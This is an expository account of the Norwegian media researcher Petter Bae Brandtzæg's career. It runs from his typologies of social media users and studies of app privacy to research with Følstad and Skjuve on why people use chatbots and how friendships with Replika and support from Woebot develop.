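# Petter Bae Brandtzæg: career and research, from social media users to social AI

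## Education, early years at SINTEF and the doctorate on social media users (2000–2012)

Petter Bae Brandtzæg is a Norwegian media researcher who studies how people use digital media and how it affects their relationships. He trained in psychology, took his doctorate in media studies and now holds two posts in Oslo. He is professor of media innovation in the University of Oslo's Department of Media and Communication, and SINTEF, a large independent research institute, lists him as a chief scientist in its group for sustainable communication technologies. He worked at SINTEF for years before he had a doctorate and kept a post there after he became a professor.

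SINTEF does contract and publicly funded research. In its profile *SINTEF Digital* on b2match, a website for finding project partners, the institute describes itself as a non-profit foundation working in technology, natural sciences, medicine and social sciences. Institute researchers tend to move from project to project, and funders usually want results they can use. Brandtzæg lists Citizen Media, CitiSense and EU Kids Online among his past projects, along with work for European companies. Working at such an institute may help explain why his academic articles so often end with advice to designers or policymakers.

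Until about 2015, Brandtzæg wrote mostly about social networking sites, services such as Facebook where people keep a profile and a list of contacts. He then turned to chatbots, programs that people use by conversing in ordinary language. His current interest is social AI, meaning AI that informs or assists people and also simulates social presence, emotional response and a continuing relationship. The Tech Policy Press contributor page *Petter Bae Brandtzaeg* lists human–AI relationships among his present themes, along with "AI individualism", his account of how people who rely on AI depend less on one another.

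### From psychology to media research

Brandtzæg took an M.Sc. in psychology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in 2000. He was at SINTEF by January 2005, when he signed a newspaper article as a researcher in its information technology division. He was a visiting scholar at New York University in 2010 and received his Ph.D. in media and communication from the University of Oslo in 2012. In 2014 he took a management programme in innovation at the Norwegian Business School.

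Brandtzæg first studied children and media. *Debatten om barn og vold i mediene atter en gang på villspor* ("The debate on children and violence in the media is on the wrong track once again"), published in the Norwegian psychologists' journal in 2004, draws on surveys by Brandtzæg, the SINTEF researcher Jan Heim and three others. Children preferred computer and video games involving sport and competition, and violent games came third. The article also points out that researchers had never agreed on what counts as violent content. Three years later, the same five researchers published *Children's usage of media technologies and psychosocial factors* (2007), which examined children's media habits alongside their psychological and social circumstances. Both studies start from a psychologist's assumption that "media use" is too broad a category to have a single effect, and that researchers should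 first find out which children use media in which ways.

In January 2005 the newspaper *Aftenposten* printed *Digital dannelse*, an opinion piece in which Brandtzæg argued that every citizen now needed digital *dannelse*, a Norwegian word that means something between education and cultivation. He was responding to a proposal in the education ministry to cut teaching hours in media studies. He wrote that regulation of media content had quickly shifted from the authorities and media companies to the home, where parents and individuals had to judge for themselves. The government also planned to give each Norwegian a personal web page for public services by that July, so anyone who could not handle the technology risked losing practical access to the state.

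Brandtzæg saw the "digital divide" as a gap between people who use and master digital media and those who do not, whereas most people writing about it at the time meant a gap between households with and without a computer. Norway suited his argument because access was already widespread there. But measuring degrees and kinds of mastery is harder than counting computers, because it requires a way to describe how people differ in what they do. Brandtzæg spent the years before his doctorate looking for one.

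### Sorting users into types

Brandtzæg settled on the user typology as his tool. It sorts users into a few types by how often they use a medium and what they use it for. Other researchers had already built typologies, but they asked different questions and gave the resulting groups different names. In *Towards a unified media-user typology (MUT)* (2010), he reviewed 22 of these studies and merged their findings into a single scheme of eight types. He hoped later researchers would use the same categories so that they could compare results.

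Researchers usually produce a typology of this kind with cluster analysis. Suppose a questionnaire asks how often people do three things on a site, from 0 (never) to 5 (daily): look at other people's profiles, write to friends, and post in discussions. Anna answers 5, 1, 0, Bjørn answers 4, 0, 0, and Cecilie answers 4, 5, 1. Each person's answers are a point in three-dimensional space, and the distance between two people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their answers. Anna and Bjørn are √(1² + 1² + 0²), or about 1.4, apart, while Anna and Cecilie are √(1² + 4² + 1²), or about 4.2, apart. Anna and Bjørn therefore make a better group, and a researcher looking at their answers might call them lurkers.

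A computer does the same thing by repetition for thousands of people and dozens of questions. In k-means, a common version, the researcher first chooses the number of groups, *k*. The program places *k* provisional centres in the space, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. This makes the total squared distance between people and their group's centre as small as the procedure can get it from those starting centres.

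The researcher has to choose the questions, the number of groups and their names, since the data do not determine them. The procedure will return five groups if it is set to find five, even where the differences between people are gradual. A typology is more credible when similar groups appear in another sample, or when a different kind of evidence, such as what users write in their own words, fits the statistical groups.

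### Five kinds of user on four Norwegian sites

In *A typology of social networking sites users* (2011), Brandtzæg and Heim applied this approach to survey answers from 5,233 users of four major Norwegian social networking sites. They identified five types of user. Sporadics visit occasionally, lurkers mostly look at what others have posted, socialisers interact with friends and acquaintances, debaters take part in discussions, and actives do a lot of everything. Quantitative and qualitative analyses both supported the typology.

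Brandtzæg and Heim wanted to understand participation inequality, the fact that a few members of an online community produce most of what the rest read. Under the usual 90-9-1 rule of thumb, ninety of every hundred members only read, nine contribute occasionally and one contributes most of the content. Brandtzæg and Heim proposed 50-30-20 for small and locally bounded communities. If the new figures are read in the same way as the old, half of the members are largely passive and a fifth are very active, so participation is far more equal than the older rule implies.

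One plausible reason for the difference is that people on a Norwegian site, even one that was large for Norway, were more likely to know each other or live near each other than readers of a global encyclopedia or discussion forum, and writing to acquaintances takes less nerve than writing to strangers. Surveys of users also tend to overstate activity, because someone who visits a site every evening is more likely to see a questionnaire and fill it in than someone who visits twice a year. The true split may therefore be somewhat closer to the old rule than 50-30-20 suggests, but only a very large bias could make 1 percent look like 20 percent.

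Brandtzæg and Heim also suggested, as one might expect of institute researchers, that site owners could tailor their design to the type of user. The differences between users that had been a matter of unequal citizenship in the public argument of 2005 were now also useful information for product developers.

### More contacts and more loneliness

In *Social networking sites* (2012), an article in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Brandtzæg moved from classifying how people use these sites to examining whether people benefit from using them. The study used a representative sample of 2,000 Norwegian internet users aged 15 to 75, surveyed in three annual waves from 2008 to 2010, as the sites were spreading through the population.

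Brandtzæg mainly measured social capital, the benefits a person can draw from relations with others. He used four measures of it, and users of social networking sites scored significantly higher than non-users on three: face-to-face interaction, number of acquaintances, and bridging capital. Bridging capital is the kind that comes from loose ties to people in other circles, such as an acquaintance who hears of a job that one's close friends don't know about.

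Social media users met others in person more often than non-users did, which suggests that time online was not mainly replacing time with people, a common worry in those years. But users, particularly men, also reported more loneliness than non-users.

The two results can both be right. Loneliness depends on what a person hoped for from their relationships as well as on how many people they see. A man with two hundred contacts and nobody to confide in will score high on both acquaintances and loneliness. The averages may also reflect different people, with sociable users raising the average for contact and a lonely minority raising the one for loneliness.

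Neither result shows that the sites caused the differences. People chose whether to join Facebook, and their reasons for choosing may account for the differences. Someone with many acquaintances has more people to find on a networking site and so more reason to join. A lonely person may join in search of company, in which case the site did not cause the loneliness. Age could also produce part of the pattern, because younger people joined sooner and live differently from older people in ways that affect how many people they meet. A statistical adjustment for age removes that explanation, but it does not rule out traits that nobody measured.

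If the same people answer all three waves of a survey, researchers can compare the change among those who joined a social media site between two waves with the change among those who didn't. If the joiners gained four acquaintances over the year and the others gained one, the difference of three is better evidence for an effect than a gap measured at a single moment, because it removes differences that existed at the start. But people may join when something else in their lives changes, such as a move to a new city, which brings both new acquaintances and loneliness without any help from a website.

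The findings Brandtzæg emphasized most are differences between users and non-users. In Norway around 2010, people who used these sites tended to have active social lives offline, so the picture of the typical user as a recluse was wrong. This comparison cannot show whether the sites made anyone more sociable or lonelier.

Cluster analysis of the study's new sample again produced five types, almost the same as before: sporadics, lurkers, socialisers, debaters and a group now named "advanced". This is decent evidence that the categories didn't merely reflect the four Norwegian sites, although the same researcher chose the approach both times. Socialisers reported more social capital than the other types.

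### Amount of use and kind of use

In *Dimensions of Internet use* (2014), Grant Blank and Darja Groselj of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the categories in existing typologies, including Brandtzæg's general scheme of eight media-user types, are not conceptually coherent. Some of the types describe how much people use a medium and others describe what they use it for. The five types of networking-site user mix the two as well, so it is unclear whether someone who logs in once a month, only to argue, is a "sporadic" or a "debater".

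Blank and Groselj addressed this by separating the amount, variety and type of use. To identify types, they applied principal components analysis, which finds activities that tend to go together, to data from the Oxford Internet Survey and found ten sets of activities. Their method groups activities, whereas Brandtzæg's groups people. Each person gets a score on all ten sets and need not belong to just one category, which removes the difficulty of classifying someone who argues only occasionally.

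The objection is logically correct, but how much it matters depends on what the types are for. Mixing amount and kind of use does little harm in a description, because the two are linked in real behaviour. People who seldom visit a site have little opportunity to develop a style of using it, and "sporadic" may be all there is to say about them. Five recognisable types are also more useful to a designer or a teacher than ten scores per person.

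If a user type is defined by both how much people use a site and what they do there, the label doesn't show which of the two made that type better or worse off than another. Brandtzæg's result on social capital suffers less from this problem than one might fear. Socialisers scored higher than advanced users, who also use the sites a great deal, so the amount of use is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison has another weakness, because socialisers were defined by their sociable behaviour online, and it is not very surprising that people who socialise a lot in one place report good connections in general.

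Brandtzæg's approach remained in use after the criticism. *The Social Media Natives* (2016), a book chapter in the same line of work, applies cluster analysis to 1,850 young people aged 9 to 16 and sorts them into socialisers (41 per cent), sporadic users (38 per cent), video users (11 per cent) and advanced users (10 per cent). These types still mix amount of use with kind of use. Debaters and lurkers no longer appear, as one would expect with younger respondents and questions about media in general, since the types depend on who is asked and about what.

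The chapter also returns to the concern from 2005. No group of pupils stood out for using computers mainly for practical or useful purposes, and entertainment had become more common than in earlier studies. Pupils' general habits were related to how often they used computers and the internet at school, so the chapter suggests that schools might be widening the divide between pupils when they should be narrowing it. This is again a correlation, open to the same doubt as the comparison of users with non-users, because keen young users may take more of the opportunities a school offers.

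## The Oslo professorship and the first chatbot studies (2013–2019)

Brandtzæg continued to study social media at SINTEF for several years after his doctorate. The csauthors publication list *Petter Bae Brandtzæg* includes articles on Facebook "likes" for humanitarian causes in 2014 and on young people's civic engagement in 2015 and 2016. His first two articles on chatbots appeared in 2017, and four of the list's five entries for 2018 are about them. He took up his university post at about the same time.

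### A post at the university

Brandtzæg probably joined the University of Oslo in 2018. The university's page about him gives no starting date for the professorship, but according to the page, he taught a course on media and politics in 2018 and directed the Centre for Research on Media Innovations from the same year. When Brandtzæg, Marika Lüders and Følstad presented *How to understand trust in news media* at a conference in October 2017, Lüders gave the university as her affiliation and Brandtzæg gave SINTEF. He still gave only SINTEF in a magazine article in the autumn of 2018, but he kept his post at SINTEF and could have used either affiliation.

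According to its staffing plan, *Stillingsplan for IMK 2016-2020* (2016), the department had a research group in media innovation and planned to advertise a permanent post in innovation in the media and cultural sector. It also needed external funding, which made up 14 percent of its budget in 2015. Only one of the ten grant applications it led that year succeeded. A researcher from a project-funded institute would have been an attractive candidate. Brandtzæg may have filled this post, but that is only a guess, because the plan names no candidates. The department advertised its permanent posts at associate professor level, so he may have started at that rank.

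He was the department's research director from 2019 to 2023 and headed its Ph.D. programme from 2020 to 2023. From 2017 to 2025 he was also a deputy member of Norway's privacy tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions by the data protection authority. He had already studied what mobile apps do with personal data.

### Trust in fact-checkers and in apps

Brandtzæg's research on trust led him from social media to AI. He studied whether people believe what they read online and whether they trust digital services with their data.

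Brandtzæg and his SINTEF colleague Asbjørn Følstad studied social media users' trust in fact-checkers in *Trust and Distrust in Online Fact-Checking Services* (2017), written for the EU-funded REVEAL project. They used a monitoring service to collect social media posts from October 2014 to March 2015 about three fact-checkers. Snopes debunks online rumours, FactCheck.org checks American politicians, and StopFake, based in Kyiv, deals with claims about the conflict in Ukraine. After removing duplicates and posts without an opinion, they had 595 posts. They coded each post as positive or negative, and as concerning the service's usefulness or its trustworthiness, which they divided into competence, good intentions and integrity.

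Most posts about Snopes (68 percent) and FactCheck.org (58 percent) were negative, while 78 percent of those about StopFake were positive. People who liked a service tended to call it useful, and people who disliked it tended to attack its honesty, often alleging a left-wing bias. Brandtzæg and Følstad concluded that some readers lacked basic trust in the checkers and that better facts alone would not fix this. They advised the services to be open about their methods, organisation and funding.

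The split between praise for usefulness and complaints about honesty is the firmer result, because it appeared for all three services. StopFake's good score is harder to interpret. For the American services, the researchers searched for phrases such as "Snopes is", which find posts that judge the service. StopFake was less well known, so they searched for its name alone, which also finds posts that merely cite it. They then coded plain descriptions of a service as positive. Together, these choices could have raised StopFake's score even if its readers thought no better of it. The researchers warned that the posts they studied did not represent users in general. In a companion study, Brandtzæg and co-authors interviewed 32 young journalists, who thought such services might be useful but would not rely on them alone.

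In *Losing Control to Data-Hungry Apps*, Brandtzæg, Pultier and Moen (2018) compared what people wanted from apps with what the apps did and what their terms promised. Antoine Pultier worked at SINTEF and Gro Mette Moen at the Norwegian Consumer Council. Their 2015 survey used a representative sample of Norwegian internet users, 960 of whom had a smartphone or tablet. More than half of these said they had repeatedly avoided an app because they did not want to give away personal information. The researchers contrasted this with an international survey in which 17 percent had stopped using an app because it invaded their privacy. The two figures are not really comparable, because it is easier to decline a new app than to give up one already in use.

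The team also tested 21 popular free Android apps in Oslo. They routed the phones' internet traffic through a laptop that recorded it, used each app for up to an hour, and then monitored it for 48 hours while it was not in use. Nineteen of the apps transmitted personal data, and together the 21 apps contacted about 600 internet domains. At least twelve passed personal data such as email addresses or device identifiers to third parties, and seven passed on location. The count of twelve is a minimum because Facebook, Snapchat and some other apps detected the interception and refused the connection. The running app Runkeeper sent users' GPS positions to a marketing company even when the app was not in use.

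Legal and consumer experts then read the terms, which averaged 5,700 words, for 20 of the apps. Three apps broke their own rules. The dating app Happn promised not to share personal data with third parties but sent users' names, ages and job status to a tracking company. Vipps, a Norwegian payment app, shared data with Facebook for purposes unrelated to payment. Both had unusually clear, privacy-friendly policies. Vague policies are harder to break, so the number of breaches doesn't reliably show which apps treat their users worst. Runkeeper, the third, changed its app after the Norwegian press reported the findings in 2016.

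The recordings are stronger evidence than the survey because they show what the apps did, at least on two phones in 2015. Both kinds of trust would soon matter with chatbots, since a user has to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answers and how much to tell it.

### Asbjørn Følstad

Følstad works in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them to suit people. Like Brandtzæg, he studied in Trondheim, where he became interested in cognitive psychology and the relation between people and machines. Solberg (2014) interviewed him for *Brukerne bestemmer* ("The users decide") just after he had finished a doctorate in psychology at the University of Oslo. The doctorate consisted of four studies of how users can help improve digital services. In one, nurses evaluated an application for hospital wards while it was still being developed.

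Solberg asked Følstad about the remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would only have asked for better horses. Følstad agreed that users have little to say about a completely new product, but said that most innovation happens within familiar technology. Chatbots were hard to classify as new or familiar, because the idea dated from the 1960s but few people in 2017 had used one much. Asking users could show why they talked to the chatbots of the time, but was less likely to show what they would do with much better ones.

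By then Brandtzæg and Følstad had worked together for about a decade. In 2008 they published a paper with Heim on how people's characteristics affected their experience of online government services. They began writing about chatbots in 2017 with *Chatbots and the new world of HCI*, a magazine article for specialists in human–computer interaction.

### Why people use chatbots

Later that year, Brandtzæg and Følstad published *Why people use chatbots* (2017), which they believed was the first study of people's motives for using chatbots. The Research Council of Norway funded it through a project on the design of human–chatbot interaction. The study relied on uses and gratifications theory, which assumes that people actively choose a medium to meet needs such as information or company.

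The American survey company Survata collected the data in April 2017. Survata recruits people who want to read an article or watch a video behind a paywall and lets them in if they answer a questionnaire. The questionnaire for this study had 17 questions, and the most important was open-ended: "What is your main reason for using chatbots?" Brandtzæg and Følstad had adapted it from a study by Brandtzæg and Heim of why people use social networking sites.

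Of the 301 people who said they had used a chatbot, 155 gave answers suggesting they meant ordinary messaging with other people. The researchers removed them and kept the other 146, of whom 94 were women and 52 were men. Their average age was 30, and most had used chatbots for two years or less.

The researchers developed categories from themes in the answers. One researcher coded every answer, the other reviewed the codes, and they changed 21 percent of them as a result. An answer could count under more than one motive, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

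| Motive | Answers (of 146) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity: getting help or information quickly and easily | 100 | 68% |
| Entertainment, including killing time | 29 | 20% |
| Social or relational purposes | 18 | 12% |
| Novelty or curiosity | 15 | 10% |
| Other | 12 | 8% |

People in the productivity group mostly wrote about speed and convenience or about finding information. Five percent of all respondents preferred a chatbot to a human helper. One explained that with a chatbot "you won't feel stupid asking important questions". Most people with social motives valued talking to the chatbot itself, and only a few used it to liven up conversations with others. One used chatbots when feeling down, as "someone to vent to without getting judged", while knowing they weren't real.

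Brandtzæg and Følstad noted that their 146 respondents had selected themselves and were early adopters, who may be unusually optimistic about technology. The 68 percent figure may therefore not hold for chatbot users in general. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, which would still leave productivity far ahead.

The filtering is a more specific concern, because the researchers decided who was a real chatbot user by reading answers to the same question they wanted to analyse. An answer such as "to talk to people" would look like a misunderstanding of the question, so the procedure was more likely to remove social motives than practical ones such as "to get answers quickly". The screening question also described chatbots as "automated online services", which may have made people think of customer service. Productivity was very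 probably the main motive among these users, but the 12 percent for social motives could easily be too low.

Brandtzæg and Følstad advised designers to make chatbots useful first, and friendly or entertaining as well where possible. They suggested that a chatbot might have to be "a tool, toy, and friend". These roles already overlapped in practice, since more than a third of the people with social or entertainment motives had also mentioned productivity.

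### What they expected and what followed

Brandtzæg and Følstad recognized that chatbots were not very good in 2017. Many had no clear purpose or gave nonsensical replies, and fewer people had taken them up than the industry had hoped. In a follow-up article, *Chatbots* (2018), they discussed two well-known failures. Ikea retired its customer-service chatbot Anna in 2016 after more than ten years. According to the company, Anna seemed too human, and people asked it silly questions, often about sex. Microsoft's Tay was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

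Brandtzæg and Følstad expected chatbots to matter anyway, for two reasons. First, people were moving from open social networks to messaging apps, which had about three billion users, and in spring 2016 Facebook and Microsoft had given developers tools to add chatbots to the companies' messaging apps. A year later, Facebook Messenger had more than 30,000 chatbots. Second, AI was improving. Researchers were starting to build chatbots on neural networks that learned to produce replies from examples, and Brandtzæg and Følstad thought these would outperform chatbots that followed hand-written rules.

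In the short run, chatbots came to be used in customer service. For *Chatbots for Customer Service*, Følstad and Skjuve (2019) interviewed 24 users of two such chatbots and found that they valued quick, adequate answers to simple questions. An occasional failure did not necessarily spoil the experience. This fits the productivity finding well, although people who contact customer service presumably already have a practical problem.

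The larger change came with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which supported the argument about AI much better than the one about messaging apps. ChatGPT became popular on its own website. Brandtzæg and Følstad had also thought that chatbots needed a range of well-chosen uses, and considered whether ready-made answer options might work better than free conversation. General-purpose chatbots combined many of those uses in one open conversation.

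The 2018 article is more perceptive about the small social group. Brandtzæg and Følstad noticed that people were confiding in Replika, a companion chatbot the two researchers would soon study at length. They suggested that confiding in a program might feel safer than confiding in a person, and wrote that nobody yet knew whether such relationships would ease or deepen loneliness in the long run.

### The CONVERSATIONS workshops

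Følstad, Brandtzæg and colleagues elsewhere in Europe also started the CONVERSATIONS workshops on chatbot research, which began in 2017 with about 30 participants. According to *Future directions for chatbot research* (Følstad, Araujo and colleagues, 2021), roughly half of them sorted the field's problems into topics, which shaped the calls for papers in later years. About 50 people came in 2019, and about 150 from more than 30 countries registered in 2020. Part of that increase may be because the 2020 workshop was online and nobody had to travel.

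Følstad was the main contact for the 2019 workshop in Amsterdam, and dblp's bibliographic record, *Chatbot Research and Design Workshop (CONVERSATIONS)*, lists him first among the editors of all six volumes of proceedings from 2019 to 2024. Brandtzæg co-edited all six. The call for papers, ISPR's *Call* (2019), lists seven challenges, the first of which is "democratizing chatbots", including using them to bridge digital divides. Brandtzæg had been writing about unequal digital skills since 2005. The other challenges range from language processing to ethics, and the participants have included computer scientists, psychologists and media researchers.

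The organisers have since widened the subject. They renamed the event a symposium in 2025, and ISPR's *Call* (2025) covers large language models and human-centred AI as well as chatbots.

In the 2021 agenda, Følstad and colleagues acknowledged that academic research on chatbots had mostly followed industry. They thought researchers knew a good deal about individual users, but that nobody had comprehensively studied chatbots' effects on society. They also asked whether people who speak to virtual assistants in a commanding way might come to speak to one another that way.

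## Research on friendship and support from chatbots with Marita Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad (from 2019)

Most of the people Brandtzæg and Følstad surveyed in 2017 used chatbots to get something done, but a few used them for company. The two researchers and their SINTEF colleague Marita Skjuve, who led much of the work, then spent several years studying people who confided in chatbots or thought of one as a friend.

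### Marita Skjuve

Skjuve works at SINTEF in the same group as Brandtzæg. In 2018 they published a book chapter on chatbots as a way to give young people health information. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), is built on three papers about the companion chatbot Replika. In 2026 she received the King's Gold Medal, which the university gives to younger researchers for outstanding work. Forskning.no reported the award in *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* (2026), an article that the university produced and paid for.

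Brandtzæg was probably one of Skjuve's supervisors, although SINTEF's record of her thesis doesn't list any. He is the last author of all three papers, and in psychology that place often goes to a senior researcher who advised on the work. Skjuve is the first author, which normally means that she did the largest share, so the account of how relationships with chatbots develop is mainly hers. Følstad is the second author. Brandtzæg is the first author of two other papers from these years, one on social support and one on friendship, with Skjuve second on both, so the comparison with human friendship is mainly his work.

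### Replika and the stages of a relationship

The company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and advertised it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) reports that it had more than 10 million users in 2022, after growing quickly during the pandemic. Users choose its name, gender and looks, and decide whether it should be a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. Replika asks about their work, family and life, and its personality changes with what it learns. Users can also let it start conversations. In 2020 it ran on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far weaker than today's models.

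For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), the first of the thesis papers, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people about how their friendships with Replika had developed. They started from social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. It holds that people become close through self-disclosure, or telling one another personal things. People begin with safe subjects and, if this is rewarding and has few drawbacks, move on to more subjects and more private ones.

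The interviewees described something similar. Most had tried Replika out of curiosity, and their first conversations were superficial. They found Replika accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, so they came to trust it, told it more and became emotionally involved. Once the relationship settled down, they might talk to Replika less often, but it still mattered to them.

The theory did not fully fit relationships with chatbots. Between people, one disclosure tends to invite another, but Replika has no private life to disclose. In her thesis, Skjuve suggests that a version of the theory for chatbots may have to allow for one-sided disclosure and treat trust as having a practical and an emotional part.

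The 18 interviewees found their relationship with Replika rewarding and thought it was good for their well-being. They gave mixed reports of how it affected the rest of their social lives, and some felt a stigma. But Skjuve and colleagues had chosen people whose relationship with Replika had lasted, so they would have missed anyone who found it dull or upsetting and deleted it in the first week.

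### Young people and support from Woebot

Meanwhile, Brandtzæg was leading Social Health Bots, a SINTEF research project that ran from 2017 to 2020. Its premise, according to SINTEF, was that young people would find it easier to ask a chatbot about mental health, and that the chatbot could then lead them to more extensive help. The project was aimed at people aged 16 to 26, according to the University of Oslo's *Social Health Bots* page. It received 13 million kroner (about 1.5 million euros), Medical Xpress reported in *Computer to give advice on mental health* (2017). The universities of Oslo and Agder and Oslo University Hospital took part in the research, and the partners included Save the Children and ung.no, an information website for young people.

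In one study from the project, as sciencenorway.no notes, researchers asked young people what support they could get from a chatbot. For *When the Social Becomes Non-Human*, Brandtzæg, Skjuve and colleagues (2021) recruited 16 people aged 16 to 21 by handing out leaflets at two Norwegian universities. The participants used Woebot for two weeks, a chatbot that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their negative thoughts. The researchers then interviewed each participant for 72 minutes on average and showed them Ungbot, an early prototype that drew its answers from ung.no.

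The interviews covered four kinds of support that researchers also distinguish between people:

- Appraisal support helps someone judge their own situation. Most participants said they got some, and several compared using Woebot to writing a diary or talking to themselves.
- Informational support is advice and facts. Most found the chatbots a quick and trustworthy source.
- Emotional support is empathy and care. Nearly half felt that Woebot gave them some, while others doubted that it could really comfort anyone.
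- Instrumental support is practical help. Some thought a chatbot could put them in touch with a psychologist or urge them to contact a friend.

One participant noted that a chatbot's advice to talk to a friend could be "really hurtful" to someone who had few.

Many participants found it easier to open up because no person was listening, and they did not expect a program to judge them or gossip. Most had no serious worries about privacy, and one felt free because "it's like no one remembers it". That was a misunderstanding, since such chatbots have to store and process conversations to give meaningful replies. Brandtzæg and colleagues were surprised at how little the participants worried and suggested that young people had not yet heard much about the risks. Three years earlier, Brandtzæg had helped show that popular apps were passing personal data to other companies, so he had good reason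 not to infer from the participants' confidence that their data were safe.

Two months later, 12 of the 16 answered a follow-up email, and six were still using Woebot. These six seemed to have particular worries they wanted help with, while the others said they would rather talk to friends. The numbers are tiny, and the four who did not reply may well have lost interest. One advantage over the Replika interviews is that the researchers picked the chatbot, so the participants had not already decided that they liked it, and several were unimpressed.

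### How a chatbot friend differs from a human one

In *My AI Friend* (2022), Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad asked whether people who call Replika a friend mean the same thing by "friend" as when they use the word for humans. They interviewed 19 users for about 20 minutes each in December 2020 and January 2021. The participants were already in a longer study of Replika users, for which the researchers had recruited mainly through Facebook and Reddit. Their ages ranged from the twenties to the sixties. Twelve were men, and nine of the 19 had a human partner.

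Each participant first described a friendship with a person and then their friendship with Replika. The researchers used thematic analysis, coding the transcripts and grouping the codes into recurring themes. Four themes came up for both kinds of friendship, but their content differed.

| Theme | Friendship with a person | Friendship with Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Both care about the other and both contribute | Some sense of mutual care, but the conversation revolves around the user |
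| Trust | Loyalty in hard times, and honesty | Freedom to say anything to something that has no bad intentions |
| Similarity | Shared interests, experiences and memories | Little in common; Replika forgets and has no experiences of its own |
| Availability | Close, but often busy | There at any hour |

Some participants valued human friends for telling them things they didn't want to hear, whereas trust in Replika mostly meant being able to speak without consequences. Luka promised a companion that was "always on your side", which is pleasant but rules out the unwelcome honesty these participants valued in a friend.

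Only a few participants considered friendship with Replika equal to human friendship, and one thought it was deeper because Replika had nobody else to talk to. Another called it "friendship lite", a useful addition and much better than having no friends. Several were uneasy about their power over Replika, which one described as "ultimately subservient to you". Others felt responsible for it, and a few said guilt made the friendship feel less voluntary on their side too.

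Such guilt can do harm. Laestadius and colleagues studied Reddit posts by Replika users and found that some had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and felt obliged to look after its supposed needs. Brandtzæg's interviewees mostly described milder feelings, but he had invited them because they had earlier called the relationship a friendship, which people hurt by Replika may not have done.

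Brandtzæg and his co-authors concluded that friendship with AI is a new, "personalized" form of friendship, centred on one person's needs and interests. They connected it with networked individualism, the sociologist Barry Wellman's account of how people use technology to build personal networks beyond family and neighbourhood. On this view, people had already begun to choose their contacts more freely and to centre their networks on themselves, and a chatbot friend takes this change further. Brandtzæg later developed the idea into a theory.

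The psychologist Sherry Turkle holds that any friendship a robot provides is an illusion. Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad rejected this view, but their interviews can't really settle the disagreement, which is about what friendship requires. They used the American Psychological Association's definition, which describes a relationship in which people tend to care about each other's needs, but they also wrote that a chatbot has no real experiences or needs. Anyone who takes the definition literally will therefore agree with Turkle, however warmly the users feel. Readers who allow the word a broader meaning, as Facebook did when it applied it to every contact, can accept "personalized friendship" as long as it is clear how much has changed.

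Most participants also called their friendship with Replika long-term. All 19 came from a larger study that lasted three months, and five had ended the friendship by the time of the interview.

### Following new users for twelve weeks

Skjuve addressed the main weakness of her first paper by studying people who had only recently begun to use Replika. For *A longitudinal study of human-chatbot relationships* (2022), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 25 of them over 12 weeks. Relationships again formed gradually and mostly as the theory predicts, but they varied much more than the 18 accounts in the first paper had suggested. People began to disclose personal things at different times, and what happened afterwards also differed.

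Users tended to grow attached to Replika when it offered many kinds of interaction and when it met a deeper need, for contact or for reflection on their own lives. Skjuve and colleagues found that unpredictable events and technical problems weakened this attachment and could end the relationship. A software update, for example, can change how the chatbot replies.

In the last of the thesis papers, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg looked more closely at what users disclosed. They sent 28 new users a questionnaire every two weeks for 12 weeks. Social penetration theory separates the breadth of disclosure, or the range of topics a person discusses, from its depth, or how personal the disclosures are. Someone who talks every night about a single bereavement, for example, discloses deeply but on only one topic.

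Users talked to Replika about a wide range of subjects, from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Conversations deepened in at least four ways, depending on the benefits and drawbacks users perceived. Some users also experienced talk about their day, or play and fantasy, as intimate. This makes it hard to measure closeness by sorting messages into personal and trivial ones, because an outsider can't tell from a message like "I had soup for lunch" whether the writer has anyone else to share it with.

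These studies are not fully independent, because some of them share participants. The four papers on Replika have 90 participants in total, but the samples of 25 and 28 overlap, and the 19 friends in Brandtzæg's paper seem to come from the same pool. The papers probably cover around 50 different people, which is also the figure Forskning.no gives for Skjuve's interviews. Forskning.no also reports that all of them had developed a close relationship with Replika. This is true of the first 18, but the newcomers' experiences were more mixed.

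Skjuve told Forskning.no that she was most surprised by how real the relationships seemed to the people in them. She concluded that the relationships and the feelings are real, and that the only difference is that the other party is not human. The interviews support this well as a description of the users' feelings. It is harder to accept that this is the only difference, since her own papers describe one-sided disclosure and a companion that could change or fail without warning.

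### Conflict, and attachment to ordinary assistants

Skjuve and Brandtzæg have since focused on conflict in *Beyond utility: Relational conflicts in human–AI relationships*, which SINTEF lists on both researchers' pages. As the title indicates, the paper concerns trouble in the relationship itself, beyond whether the chatbot is useful. The earlier interviews had already revealed several sources of such trouble, including forgotten conversations, guilt, and the imbalance of power between user and program.

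Companies can cause conflict too. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) recounts how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back for a time because so many users complained. The study combined a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT with 30 interviews, and it found companionship with both. This partly addresses a limitation Brandtzæg and his co-authors had acknowledged, that they had studied friends of only one chatbot. People evidently can become attached to a chatbot that wasn't designed for friendship. The study also suggests that some of the complaints from 2020, such as Replika's poor memory, were due to the technology of the time, while the appeal of constant availability has lasted.

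### Are lonely people "saved by AI"?

Brandtzæg presented this research to a wider audience in *Can you be friends with Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), an interview with the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, a Swiss think tank. He said that AI friends are patient and always available, and that people value them as a safe place to open up, but that relying on them too much could weaken social skills. Asked which groups he would advise to make friends with AI, he declined to give specific recommendations, partly because "we know too little about the impact of such AI".

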